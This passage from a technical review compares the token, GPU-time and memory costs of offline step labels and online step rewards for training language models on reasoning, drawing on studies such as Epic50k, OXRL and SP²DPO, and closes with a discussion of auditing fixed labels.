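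A rule-based program labelled the puzzle steps using almost no compute, while GPT-4 labelled the GSM8K steps. On a sample of 116 solutions, GPT-4 agreed with each of three human annotators 86% or 87% of the time, and the humans agreed with each other 88% to 91% of the time.

### A cost model

A Monte Carlo label has a cost in tokens, because a model has to write $K$ continuations for each step. If a continuation has $L$ tokens on average, labelling a dataset costs

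$$C_{\mathrm{off}} = N \, n \, m \, K \, L$$

Suppose that an online run makes $U$ updates with $B$ solutions each and estimates credit from $K'$ continuations per step. Its step signal costs

$$C_{\mathrm{on}} = U \, B \, m \, K' \, L$$

and $R$ runs cost $R$ times as much. The two approaches break even after

$$R^* = \frac{C_{\mathrm{off}}}{C_{\mathrm{on}}} = \frac{N \, n \, K}{U \, B \, K'}$$

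runs. The number of steps and the length of the continuations cancel, provided that they are the same in both cases.

For example, with 10,000 problems, 4 solutions per problem, 8 steps per solution, 8 continuations per step and 200 tokens per continuation, labelling every step takes 512 million tokens. An online run of 500 updates, with 64 solutions per update and 4 continuations per step, takes about 205 million. Labelling therefore uses as many tokens as 2.5 online runs, so reusing the labels saves tokens from the third run onwards. The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

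| Change to the example | Offline, once | Online, per run | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 512 million | 205 million | 2.5 runs |
| Binary search tests 3 prefixes per solution | 192 million | 205 million | 0.9 runs |
| 4 continuations per step offline | 256 million | 205 million | 1.25 runs |
| A filter discards 60% of the labelled solutions | 1,280 million | 205 million | 6.25 runs |
| 1,000 updates per online run | 512 million | 410 million | 1.25 runs |
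| 100 updates per online run | 512 million | 41 million | 12.5 runs |

In the row with the filter, the developer labels 100,000 solutions and keeps 40,000, discarding about the same share as Zhang and colleagues did.

Relabelling can cancel the advantage of offline labels. Monte Carlo labels depend on the completer, so a developer may want new ones for each new model. If each model gets only two training runs, full labelling takes 512 million tokens per model and online scoring takes 410 million. The comparison depends on how many runs share a set of labels, so offline labels suit searches for good training settings. Ten runs with different learning rates can share one set, whereas ten online runs would take about 2 billion tokens.

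Doubling the number of steps in a solution roughly quadruples the number of tokens, because there are twice as many prefixes and the average continuation is about twice as long. With binary search, the number of tokens only slightly more than doubles.

### Epic50k

In *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, Sun, Du and colleagues (2025) report that building Epic50k, a dataset of 50,000 step labels, took about 260 hours on four A100 GPUs. That is about 1,040 GPU-hours, or 75 seconds of GPU time per label.

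They used two completers with 7 and 8 billion parameters. A step counts as correct if the completers' success rate after it, weighted by token probabilities, is more than half their success rate from the question alone. An occasional lucky recovery is therefore not enough to mark a wrong step as correct. To find the first error, the program uses a binary search that starts earlier in the solution for hard problems and later for easy ones. It samples between 16 and 72 continuations per prefix, stopping once it has at least ten correct ones. Sun and colleagues compared this adaptive search with two simpler methods that always sampled 48 continuations, using the same 800 wrong solutions:

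| Search method | Prefixes tested | Continuations | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 4,204 | 209,810 | 76.67 million |
| Binary search | 2,620 | 133,780 | 42.52 million |
| Adaptive binary search | 2,539 | 70,400 | 27.30 million |

Ordinary binary search saved 45% of the tokens, less than the 62.5% in the illustrative example. The step-by-step method could stop at the first error, so it needed only about five tests per solution, although the solutions averaged ten steps. The adaptive version tested only 3% fewer prefixes than ordinary binary search, so its additional savings came mainly from sampling fewer continuations.

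Even the adaptive search used about 34,000 tokens per solution, compared with 12,800 for full labelling in the illustrative example. Labelling 40,000 solutions this way would take 1.37 billion tokens, and the labels would break even after 6.7 online runs. The extra sampling may be worthwhile if it makes the labels more accurate. With the same 1.5-billion-parameter base model, a PRM trained on Epic50k averaged an F1 of 35.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 26.6 for one trained on the much larger Math-Shepherd dataset. A PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels reached 41.1.

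### The cost of scoring steps online

Monte Carlo sampling is one of the most compute-intensive ways to score steps during training. Kim and colleagues estimated how long several scorers would take over a run of 500 updates, with four attempts per update and up to ten turns per attempt, or up to 20,000 step scores. They measured the time per step on one A6000 GPU with a 7-billion-parameter policy. The totals below are that time multiplied by 20,000.

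| Source of the step score | Time per step | Time for 20,000 scores |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR's two-stage probe | 0.2 milliseconds | 4 seconds |
| Policy's probability of the known answer | 30–50 milliseconds | 10–17 minutes |
| GPT-4o-mini as a judge | 500 milliseconds | 2.8 hours |
| Tree sampling with four branches per step | 5–25 seconds | 28–139 hours |

The probe needs no extra pass through the policy. Scoring a step by the probability of the known answer takes one extra pass, and tree sampling requires generating several new continuations of the attempt.

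The totals for the slower methods are probably too high, because they are based on scoring one step at a time. A GPU can generate many branches together, and a program can send many requests to a judge at once. Parallel requests shorten the wait but don't reduce the fee for using the judge.

The probe must also be fitted before training. Kim and colleagues used 1,600 labelled attempts per dataset, and fitting took about 30 seconds on an ordinary processor. That time excludes making the data, which included using GPT-4o-mini to plant errors in attempts. Like offline labels, the fitted probe can be reused in many runs.

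### Why tokens are not GPU time

To generate a token, a GPU has to read all of the model's parameters from memory. It can extend hundreds of continuations at once with a single read, so each token takes much less GPU time in a large batch. A training update needs a forward pass, which computes the model's predictions, and a backward pass, which computes how to change each parameter. By a common rule of thumb, the two together take about three times as much arithmetic as the forward pass alone.

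*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) compared Monte Carlo step rewards with outcome rewards for the same number of generated tokens. With the $k=4$ Monte Carlo reward, continuations made up 91% of the tokens, and the policy got only 50 updates, compared with 584 with outcome rewards. The Monte Carlo run took 0.14 hours on an H200 GPU, and the outcome-only run took 0.43 hours. Each Monte Carlo update used about 12 times as many tokens but less than 4 times as much GPU time.

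The difference comes from how each run spent its time. The Monte Carlo run spent 73% of it generating continuations in large batches, while the outcome-only run spent 61% on updates. In another version that also trained the policy on the continuations, updates took 45 seconds per iteration, compared with 6 seconds in the outcome-only run. Sampling a continuation to estimate a step's value therefore takes much less time than sampling it and training on it.

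The break-even point of 2.5 runs is fairly robust to this problem because both sides are measured in generated tokens. Comparing with PRIME is harder, since it needs no continuations but trains a second model. Suppose that each solution in the illustrative online run has 400 tokens, so that the 32,000 solutions total 12.8 million tokens. The reference model processes each token once, and the PRM processes it once for the reward and then trains on it. By the rule of thumb, this takes as much arithmetic as five forward passes over the solutions, or as generating about 64 million tokens per run. Full offline labelling would break even with PRIME only after eight runs.

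Training runs also have costs besides the step signal. *SetGRPO* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the time taken by ordinary GRPO with a 4-billion-parameter policy and a language model that grades whole responses. Each update took 82 seconds, with 48 spent on sampling, 18 on grading and 16 on everything else, including changing the parameters. The run took 22.8 GPU-hours. Sampling took most of the time here, unlike in the outcome-only run above, perhaps because responses could be as long as 4,096 tokens.

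Offline preference training skips both sampling and grading. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with DPO in 4 hours 20 minutes on four A100s, or 17.3 GPU-hours. SimPO, a preference loss without a reference model, took 3 hours 11 minutes on the same hardware, or 12.7 GPU-hours. Their dataset contained pairs of whole responses, and neither figure includes making those pairs. The GRPO run used a different model, task and dataset, so its 22.8 GPU-hours don't show how much more compute online training needs.

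### Which models have to be in memory?

A model in training takes up far more memory than a frozen one. In a common setup with the Adam optimiser, each parameter in training needs about 16 bytes, for the parameter itself, its gradient and the optimiser's records. A frozen parameter needs 2 bytes. A 7-billion-parameter model therefore takes about 112 GB in training and 14 GB when frozen. If every model in the table has 7 billion parameters, the totals are:

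| Method | Models in training | Frozen models | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with stored reference probabilities, SimPO or ORPO | Policy | None | 112 GB |
| DPO with the reference model loaded | Policy | Reference model | 126 GB |
| GRPO with Monte Carlo credit or a probe | Policy | Reference model | 126 GB |
| GRPO with a frozen PRM | Policy | Reference model, PRM | 140 GB |
| PPO with outcome rewards | Policy, value model | Reference model | 238 GB |
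| PRIME with RLOO | Policy, PRM | Reference model | 238 GB |

PRIME's trained PRM takes up as much memory as PPO's value model, whereas a frozen PRM adds only 14 GB.

These totals leave out the intermediate results of each pass, which can be large. Online methods also need memory for generation. Many programs keep a second copy of the policy for this, which adds 14 GB. They also keep a cache of results for every token so far. For Llama 3 8B, the cache takes about 0.13 MB per token, so 64 responses of 4,096 tokens need about 34 GB. Monte Carlo credit multiplies the number of responses, but continuations from the same prefix can share the prefix's part of the cache.

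Offline labelling also needs memory for generation, but not at the same time as training. A developer can load a large labelling model, store its labels and unload it before training starts. In online training, the scorer has to be available throughout, often on separate GPUs. Huang and colleagues report peak memory use of 61 GB for GRPO, but their 32-billion-parameter grader alone would need about 64 GB at 2 bytes per parameter, so the reported peak probably excludes the grader.

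Developers can divide a model among several GPUs or train only a small set of added parameters. Kim and colleagues did both, which let them train a 7-billion-parameter policy on two 48 GB GPUs.

### Waiting for the slowest sample

In standard online training, an update can't start until the policy has finished every solution in the batch. Suppose that 63 of 64 solutions have 400 tokens and the other has 4,000. The long solution raises the total number of tokens by only 14%, but generation takes up to ten times as long. For most of that time, the GPU is extending a single solution, which uses little of its capacity. Monte Carlo credit adds another wait, because the program can't compute the advantages until the slowest continuation has finished. Agents may also have to wait for websites or software tools.

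Long solutions delay offline labelling much less than online training. No update depends on them, so the program can start on the next problem as soon as there is room on the GPU. A developer can also finish sooner by dividing the problems among more GPUs. Extra GPUs help less in online training, because each update needs solutions from the policy that the previous update produced. If every batch contains one 4,000-token solution and the policy writes 100 tokens per second, 500 updates take at least 5.6 hours, however many solutions the program generates in parallel.

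A limit on response length shortens the wait but cuts off some long solutions that might have been correct. Alternatively, the program can generate the next batch while still training on the last one. The GPUs then spend less time idle, but the new solutions come from a slightly older policy.

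## Which gives the better model for the same compute?

A step signal that takes a lot of compute may still be worth using if it produces a better model than a less demanding signal would on the same compute budget. Few published comparisons test this, because most give each method the same number of updates instead of the same compute. For example, *Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports 12.9% higher accuracy than GRPO and 7.2% higher than PRIME after 432 updates each. Its responses were nearly a third shorter than GRPO's, so its advantage over GRPO might be larger if both methods were given the same number of tokens. Methods that sample continuations would do worse in a comparison by tokens, because the continuations add tokens to each update.

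No study seems to have compared offline step labels with an online step signal on equal compute budgets. The evidence is indirect and comes from tests of online step rewards against final-answer rewards, and from tests of online against offline training in which the signal applies to whole solutions.

### Step rewards with a fixed budget

*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* is the most careful test of online step rewards. A team at Case Western Reserve University published it in November 2026. It covers 1,668 training runs on six Qwen and Llama models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The baseline is outcome-only GRPO, which rewards only the final answer. In each update, the policy generates eight solutions to each of eight problems from MATH.

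The main step reward is Monte Carlo credit, which the program adds to the GRPO advantage. The program cuts each solution into six segments at fixed token positions and samples $k$ continuations from each of the five cuts. Because the positions are fixed, a segment may contain several lines of working or end in the middle of one.

The team set a token budget for each model, equal to the number of tokens that training with the $k=4$ reward generates in about 48 updates. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct this was 12.25 million tokens. The budget includes continuations and discarded solutions. The team also timed every stage of training to compare methods at equal GPU time. Accuracy was the share of correct answers among eight sampled solutions to each of 200 test problems, measured when the budget ran out rather than at each run's best checkpoint.

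The team expected gains of only a point or two, about as much as accuracy varies between runs with different random seeds. Before the main runs of each study, they therefore preregistered their hypotheses, main comparisons and margins for calling two methods equivalent. Competing methods used the same problems and evaluation samples under each seed. The team kept the plans in its own files instead of a public registry, so the evidence for their timing is weaker. They last modified 27 of the 34 plan files before the first main run, and six of the other seven changed only in comments after it.

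With four continuations per cut, the Monte Carlo reward was 1.5 percentage points ahead of outcome-only GRPO after the same number of updates, but 14.3 points behind after the same number of tokens. Continuations used 91% of its tokens, so it completed only 50 updates, compared with 584 for outcome-only GRPO. The team then repeated the comparison with twelve new seeds and different numbers of continuations. The last three columns show the difference from outcome-only GRPO in percentage points.

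| Continuations per cut | Share of tokens | Updates | Equal updates | Equal tokens | Equal training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 163 | +1.4 | −6.8 | −2.2 |
| 2 | 83% | 92 | +1.8 | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| 4 | 91% | 50 | +1.0 | −14.9 | −7.8 |

For the same number of tokens, one continuation per cut did much better than four, even though it gives a very rough estimate of the success rate. With four continuations, randomness in the continuations accounted for only 4% of the mean squared size of an update. Most of the noise came from other sources, such as which solutions the policy happened to write, so training on more solutions helped much more than sampling extra continuations at each cut.

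The Monte Carlo reward with four continuations also scored lower at equal tokens on three Qwen3 models, by 8.0 to 10.0 points, and on GSM8K, by 9.8 points. The size of the gap depends on the limit on solution length. The main experiments stopped solutions at 380 tokens, which cut off 73% of the starting model's attempts. Each run therefore improved partly by learning to finish within the limit, and a run with only 50 updates had little chance to learn this. With a limit of 768 tokens, the gap at equal tokens was 6.6 points.

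### Giving step rewards more time

The equal-time results in the table compare the methods when the Monte Carlo reward has used up its tokens. With four continuations, that took only about a third as long as outcome-only GRPO needed for the same number of tokens, so a step reward might catch up with more training. To test this, the team ran another preregistered study with eight seeds and the 768-token limit. They trained each method for as long as outcome-only GRPO needed to reach its token budget, about 1.3 hours on an A100.

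| Method | Difference from outcome-only GRPO | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo reward, four continuations | −3.3 | −4.3 to −2.4 |
| Monte Carlo reward, one continuation | −1.1 | −2.8 to +0.5 |
| VinePPO-style credit | −1.1 | −1.7 to −0.4 |
| Training on the continuations as well | −5.2 | −6.3 to −4.1 |

None of the four did better than outcome-only GRPO. The result for one continuation is inconclusive because its interval includes both a small gain and a loss of nearly three points.

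The VinePPO-style method uses only changes in the success rate as its advantage, rather than adding them to GRPO's. It also takes four optimiser steps on each batch instead of one. In pilots with three seeds, taking four steps raised accuracy by 7.7 points at equal tokens with the ordinary Monte Carlo reward, but lowered it by 5.9 points with outcome-only GRPO. Reusing samples seems to help when the compute budget allows only a few batches and to hurt when a method already makes hundreds of updates.

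This doesn't refute the original VinePPO results, which include faster training than PPO and higher accuracy than GRPO. The Case Western team adapted VinePPO's credit calculation to a different training setup. The original sampled nine continuations at every reasoning step, started from models already fine-tuned on the task, and penalised drift from the reference model.

The team also ran a three-seed pilot of the process-supervised GRPO from *DeepSeekMath*, using a frozen 7-billion-parameter PRM. Accuracy fell to 4.3%, compared with 40.8% for outcome-only GRPO, for reasons other than the token cost of the step signal. Adding a final-answer reward did not prevent the collapse.

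### Value models

A value model can assign credit to steps without sampling continuations. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* tested a simple one, a linear regression that predicts the chance of success from the policy's hidden states and is refitted at every update on earlier solutions. One version credits each segment with the change in predicted success. At equal tokens, over 24 seeds, it finished 0.4 points below outcome-only GRPO, a difference small enough to be noise. Another version subtracts the prediction from the final reward. It finished 0.7 points above outcome-only GRPO, but the lead appeared only at the last evaluation. The regression added almost a quarter to the training time, and at equal training time the two versions were 1.2 and 0.7 points below outcome-only GRPO, respectively.

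In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) found that a value model does help under some conditions. They compared PPO, which trains a value model, with GRPO in more than 1,200 runs, 96 of them with language models. The result depended on the batch size (the number of solutions per update) and on how far PPO replaced actual rewards with the value model's predictions. In mathematics with a 3-billion-parameter model, PPO that relied lightly on these predictions outperformed GRPO at 64 solutions per update but only matched it from 256 upwards. When PPO relied on them heavily, GRPO overtook it at 1,024.

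To explain this, Wei and colleagues estimate how closely an update follows the direction that would improve accuracy fastest. For a batch of $B$ solutions, the expected cosine between the two directions is roughly

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

Here $\nu$ measures the noise in the update, and $c$ is the cosine that remains when the batch is large enough to average out the noise. A value model reduces $\nu$, but errors in its predictions can also reduce $c$, and a larger batch doesn't correct those errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that PPO has $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 100$, while GRPO has $c = 1$ and $\nu = 400$. With 16 solutions, the cosine is 0.30 for PPO and 0.20 for GRPO. The two methods are level at about 433 solutions, and with 1,024 the cosine is 0.76 for PPO and 0.85 for GRPO.

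On harder tasks, value models seem to keep their advantage up to larger batch sizes. For agents that carry out tasks on the command line, GRPO caught up with PPO only at 2,048 solutions per update, the largest batch tested. Once the two methods reach similar accuracy, GRPO takes less compute because it has no value model to train. Wei and colleagues therefore conclude that value models are most worthwhile on small compute budgets.

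The Case Western team also used 64 solutions per update but found no clear benefit from a value model. One likely reason is that its value model made worse predictions. It was a regression on only the policy's hidden states, while Wei and colleagues' mathematics runs used a pretrained network that was given the reference answer and a solution.

### Why a gradient test can mislead

Developers can test a step reward with little compute before they train with it. They take a fixed batch of solutions, compute the update that the reward would produce, and compare it with an independent estimate of the gradient of accuracy, the direction in which accuracy rises fastest. The Monte Carlo reward did very well on this test. Its update has a part that no reweighting of whole solutions could produce, and that part had an average cosine of 0.84 with the corresponding part of the estimated gradient. Shuffling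 the step rewards within each solution reduced the cosine to about zero.

A second version of the test also takes noise into account. If $u$ is the update and $\hat h$ the estimated gradient, its efficiency is

$$\frac{\big(\mathbb{E}\,\langle u, \hat h \rangle\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|u\|^2}$$

The numerator is large if updates consistently point in a useful direction, and the denominator is large if they are noisy. With four continuations, the Monte Carlo reward was 1.56 times as efficient as outcome-only GRPO per update, but only 0.145 times as efficient per generated token, because each update used about eleven times as many tokens.

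The per-token test correctly predicted that one continuation would do better than two, and two better than four. It predicted the size of the differences less reliably. To turn efficiency into a prediction, the team assumed that a reward half as efficient per token would need twice as many tokens to reach the same accuracy. This overestimated the accuracy of all five step rewards they checked, by 0.8 to 1.8 points on average. It predicted average leads of 2.0 and 0.9 points for the two value-model versions, but the actual leads were 0.2 and 0.0.

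The efficiency formula describes one step from the starting model, with the best possible step size for each reward. Real training takes many steps with a fixed learning rate while the policy changes. In a separate study with equal numbers of updates, the team gave the Monte Carlo reward a large weight, and accuracy fell 12.4 points below that of outcome-only GRPO. The reward's cosine with the estimated gradient stayed above 0.96 throughout, but the policy's output became more random and drifted far from the starting model. The direction was still useful, but the policy seems to have moved too far along it. With smaller weights, accuracy was within three points of outcome-only GRPO.

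### Other uses for the compute

A developer could use the same compute to choose better problems. GRPO learns nothing from a problem when the sampled solutions are all right or all wrong. The Case Western team therefore used a regression to predict how often the policy would solve each of 24 candidate problems. They trained on the six problems with predicted solve rates closest to 50%, plus two random problems. With the same number of tokens, this raised accuracy by 1.7 points for Qwen3-0.6B and 0.8 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The other four models showed no significant gain on the same pool of problems.

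Even these gains were no larger than those from tuning the baseline. The team doubled outcome-only GRPO's initial learning rate and, on one model, also let the rate decay during training. This brought its accuracy within half a point of the method that chose problems. A step reward's lead of a point or two may therefore reflect a poorly tuned baseline.

A signal computed before training can also save compute within a single run. *sGPO* (2026) runs a one-time profiling pass before reinforcement learning. In mathematics, it used 2.5 to 3.1 times less compute than DAPO, including the profiling pass, and reached similar or slightly higher accuracy. DAPO is a version of GRPO that discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. The profile does not label reasoning steps, so this result doesn't show that offline step labels would save as much.

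The evidence against step rewards comes from small models and short runs. The average run in the Case Western project took 0.9 GPU-hours, and all the training problems had numeric answers that a program could check. In the comparisons with matched budgets, the team tested step rewards only on Qwen models. They tested neither offline step labels nor a separately trained implicit PRM such as PRIME's. PRIME needed 40% as many updates as an outcome-only run to reach the same training reward, so it would save time if each update took less than 2.5 times as long. Its updates could be that fast because PRIME needs no continuations.

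### Online and offline training with whole-solution signals

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared online and offline training in a common software framework, OXRL. The study used about 240 runs and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Its online method was SGRPO, a version of GRPO that samples four solutions per problem. The offline methods used either reference solutions or stored preferences between whole solutions. All the models trained on GSM8K problems. These are the results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which scored 31.2% on GSM8K before this training:

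| Method | GSM8K | MATH | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGRPO | 58.0% | 26.6% | 2.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.4% | 27.0% | 0.23 |
| KTO | 51.2% | 26.6% | 0.38 |
| DPO | 49.1% | 26.5% | 0.33 |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 26.7% | 0.23 |

Online training beat DPO by 8.9 points on GSM8K but took more than eight times as much GPU time. Supervised fine-tuning on the reference solutions gained 5.3 of those points and took less time than DPO. The study did not test whether DPO would improve with more pairs or longer training, so it doesn't show which method gives the better model for 2.8 GPU-hours. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, online training scored 1.5 points lower than DPO, even though it took 6.1 GPU-hours and DPO took 0.07. Li suggests that the larger model wrote enough correct solutions to learn from, which would explain why online training became useful.

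The methods score nearly the same on MATH. The best and worst are 0.54 points apart, or 27 of 5,000 problems, which is about as much as a single score could vary by chance. The online advantage on GSM8K did not carry over to these harder problems. None of the models trained on MATH, however, so online training on MATH itself might still have helped.

The study also has no online results for the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models, because each online run needed two GPUs. The 8.9-point online advantage is weak evidence about larger models, because the ranking of the offline methods changed with size. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO went from last place to first with 85.8% on GSM8K, ahead of DPO at 83.9% and supervised fine-tuning at 76.4%.

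Li also compared plain DPO with 19 variants, using five seeds for each. None was significantly better after a correction for the number of comparisons, and SimPO was significantly worse. But plain DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so a test with five seeds could reliably detect only differences of more than about five points. ORPO's 4.1-point lead over DPO, for example, was not significant. None of the variants used step labels, as Step-DPO does. One variant that adjusts $\beta$ during training averaged 4.0 points below plain DPO and varied widely between runs. That difference was not significant either, but the result suggests that changing $\beta$ can make training unstable.

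While checking the results, Li found a bug that affected the random seeds. PyTorch's DistributedSampler sets the order of the training examples and uses seed 0 unless given another. The OXRL code did not pass on the seed, so offline runs with supposedly different seeds were identical. DPO scored exactly 51.18% under all three seeds at 1.5 billion parameters. After the fix, its scores ranged from 48.2% to 49.6%, while SimPO's average fell from 43.4% to 38.7%. With the old DPO score, the online lead would have been 6.8 points instead of 8.9. For 12 of the 20 preference losses, the final loss value was still identical across five seeds, although the reported accuracies varied, so it is unclear how independent those runs were.

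### Offline training for research agents

For agents that search the web, online training also requires payments to outside services. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran GRPO on an 8-billion-parameter research agent and spent about $350 on search fees in 50 updates, each of which took 20 to 30 minutes. They then trained their main agent entirely offline, first on 33,000 recorded research sessions and then with DPO on 21,000 preference pairs. A language model scored whole sessions to create the pairs, so this method did not use step labels either.

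DPO improved the agent by 1.0 to 3.9 points on each of six benchmarks. The table compares the final agent with WebExplorer-8B, an agent of the same size trained with online reinforcement learning. Zhou and colleagues estimate that training WebExplorer cost more than $2,918 in search fees.

| Benchmark | OffSeeker-8B, offline | WebExplorer-8B, online |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 51.5 | 47.6 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 26.6 | 31.8 |
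| BrowseComp | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 13.8 | 12.4 |
| XBench-DeepSearch | 49.0 | 53.0 |
| WebWalkerQA | 61.7 | 58.0 |

Each agent leads on three benchmarks, but they trained on different data, so comparing them is only weak evidence about the training method. Comparing the same agent before and after online training is more informative, and the effect varies widely. Online training added 6.7 to 15.8 points on four benchmarks for WebSailor-v2, a 30-billion-parameter agent, but changed DeepDive-9B's scores on three benchmarks by −0.6 to +3.0 points. Offline training can therefore produce a competitive small agent, but it may miss a large further gain.

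Zhou and colleagues list OffSeeker's search fees as zero because they count only searches made during training, but collecting the recorded sessions also required searches. The questions they generated took an average of 11.2 tool calls each, and they assume a price of $1 per 1,000 searches. If every call were a search, the 33,000 sessions would have cost about $370, roughly the same as the GRPO run. But they released the sessions, so other developers can train on them without paying those fees.

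### Offline step labels and online step signals

*Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization* (2025) comes closest to the missing comparison, using a model to judge individual steps in both offline and online training. It describes offline training as faster, more stable and using less memory, and online training as more flexible. Its offline experiments compare learning from wrong solutions with learning from correct ones, but they don't compare offline with online training on the same compute budget.

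Theory gives some reason to expect online supervision to work better. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) proves that preference learning can fail with high probability when the data come from a fixed source, and that sampling from the latest policy can avoid this failure. The theorems do not account for the compute that the extra sampling uses.

*How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) compared online and offline DPO on protein structure prediction, using the same number of judgements for each. A scoring program judged 100, 500 or 1,000 predicted structures for one protein. Offline DPO's TM-score, on which 1 is a perfect match, stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 in all three cases. Online DPO scored about the same at 100 judgements but reached 0.71 at 1,000. The program judged whole structures, so this is only an analogy for judging reasoning steps.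 It suggests that online training may make better use of a large number of judgements, while a small number may not be enough to show a difference.

For language models, the evidence comes from three kinds of comparison:

| Comparison | Difference in accuracy | Was compute equal? |
|---|---|---|
| Offline training with step information, against final answers only | Usually +0.3 to +4.4 points on MATH or MATH-500 | No, some methods needed extra labelling or sampling |
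| Online training against offline DPO, both judging whole solutions | +8.9 points on GSM8K at 1.5 billion parameters, −1.5 at 0.5 billion | No, online training took about 8 and 90 times as much GPU time |
| Online Monte Carlo step rewards against online final-answer rewards | −1.1 to −5.2 points on MATH with the longer training time | Yes |

These differences can't simply be added together, because the models, tests and budgets differ. They suggest that a developer with a program that checks final answers should hesitate before using most of an online compute budget on continuations. They are much weaker evidence about problems without checkable answers, where final-answer rewards may not be available.

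The compute needed for labelling also makes it hard to predict which method would win a direct comparison. The online run in OXRL took about 2.5 GPU-hours more than the DPO run. Generating the PRM's training data for Full-Step-DPO took 8.5 GPU-hours, so offline training that reused such labels would use less total GPU time only from the fourth run. This is a rough estimate, because the two projects used different models and GPUs. A fair experiment would start both methods from the same model and problems, include labelling in the offline budget, and report accuracy after one run and after several runs that share the labels.

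## What can be audited when the signal is fixed in advance?

Because an offline signal exists before training starts, an auditor can check it before it affects a model. The auditor can read the labels, estimate from a sample how many are wrong, trace each label to the person or program that made it, and correct mistakes. The developer can then freeze the corrected labels and train on them repeatedly, changing one thing at a time.

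A fairly small sample is enough to estimate the overall error rate. If 5% of a million step labels are wrong, a random sample of 400 will contain about 20 errors, and the estimated rate will have a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. Random sampling is much less useful for finding rare errors. If one label in 1,000 is wrong and all the errors are in problems about discounts, there is a 67% chance that a sample of 400 contains none of them. Sampling each type of problem separately makes such clusters easier to find.

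*Let's Verify Step by Step* and similar projects mostly discuss collecting labels, while *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) covers what to do with wrong ones. It defines cleaning preference data as finding wrongly labelled pairs and either removing them or correcting their labels. If someone has marked "£36 − £9 = £25" as better than "£36 − £9 = £27", swapping the labels fixes the pair. If the two options are £25 and £26, both are wrong, so the pair has to be removed.

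### SP²DPO

Plain DPO uses the same $\beta$ for every pair. *SP²DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives each pair its own $\beta$ and stores all the values before training. The method works on pairs of whole responses and does not rate individual reasoning steps, but it is a detailed example of an offline schedule that people can audit.

Three language models (Qwen-Max, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) rated 59,960 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general requests with preferred and rejected answers. Each model rated each pair three times, under differently worded instructions. A rating consists of a category, such as safety, factuality or style, and two numbers between 0 and 1. The magnitude $m$ is the size of the difference between the responses, and the confidence $c$ is how sure the rater is that the difference is real and the preferred response is better. A fixed rule turns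 the nine ratings of pair $i$ into its $\beta$:

$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3}\Big[0.03 + 0.27 \cdot \mathrm{median}_{k}\big(m_{ijk}\, c_{ijk}\big)\Big]$$

where $j$ is the rater and $k$ the version of the instructions. The result always lies between 0.03 and 0.3. The category has no effect on $\beta$ and is there for auditors. These are the numbers for one pair from the log:

| Rater | $m \times c$ under the three instructions | Median | $\beta$ |
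|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Max | 0.72, 0.72, 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.224 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.63, 0.315, 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.200 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.42, 0.42, 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.143 |
| Mean | | | 0.189 |

The median limits the influence of GPT-5-mini's one low rating. The bigger problem is that both responses in this pair are wrong. The prompt asks whether "beginning" an organisation implies "starting" one, and both answer no. The preferred response also invents a sentence about a journalist that isn't in the prompt. All nine ratings had a confidence of 0.7 or 0.9, so the pair got a $\beta$ nearly twice the common default of 0.1. He and colleagues present it as an ordinary example of a medium $\beta$. The mistake is easy to find in the log, but nine ratings from three raters did not prevent it.

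The log has 58 columns, including every rating, the medians and the final $\beta$. It contains no written reasons because the raters were instructed not to give any, so an auditor can see that GPT-5-mini gave a low rating under one set of instructions, but not why. He and colleagues also recommend recording the exact dataset version, the raw outputs of every call (including failures), the rule for combining ratings, and the benchmark version. Failures can change what is in the dataset. Of 61,023 usable pairs, 1,063 were dropped because their ratings were incomplete. Content filters were one cause, and they probably affect sensitive prompts more than others.

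He and colleagues compared their schedules with plain DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares two answers to each of 805 prompts. The scores below are win rates in percent, adjusted for answer length. For the single $\beta$, they tried 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 and kept the best.

| Model | Before training | Random $\beta$ per pair | Tuned single $\beta$ | SP²DPO, all raters | SP²DPO, best schedule |
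|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4.81 | 6.02 | 7.45 | 6.82 | 7.55 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 38.96 | 39.35 | 41.08 | 41.02 | 42.15 |
| Mistral-7B | 13.68 | – | 32.57 | – | 31.23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.65 | 32.02 | 34.80 | 34.19 | 34.19 |

The default schedule, which combines all the raters, scored below the tuned single $\beta$ on all three models that He and colleagues tested it on. The best schedule beat the tuned single $\beta$ on two models out of four, by 0.10 and 1.07 points. That comparison favours SP²DPO, because the best schedule was chosen from more candidates than the three values of the single $\beta$, using the same benchmark scores. The default schedule did beat random values by 0.8 to 2.2 points, so the ratings seem to carry some useful information. Its practical advantage is that one file can serve several models without a separate search for $\beta$, though making that file takes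 about 540,000 rating calls.

### Recorded derivations

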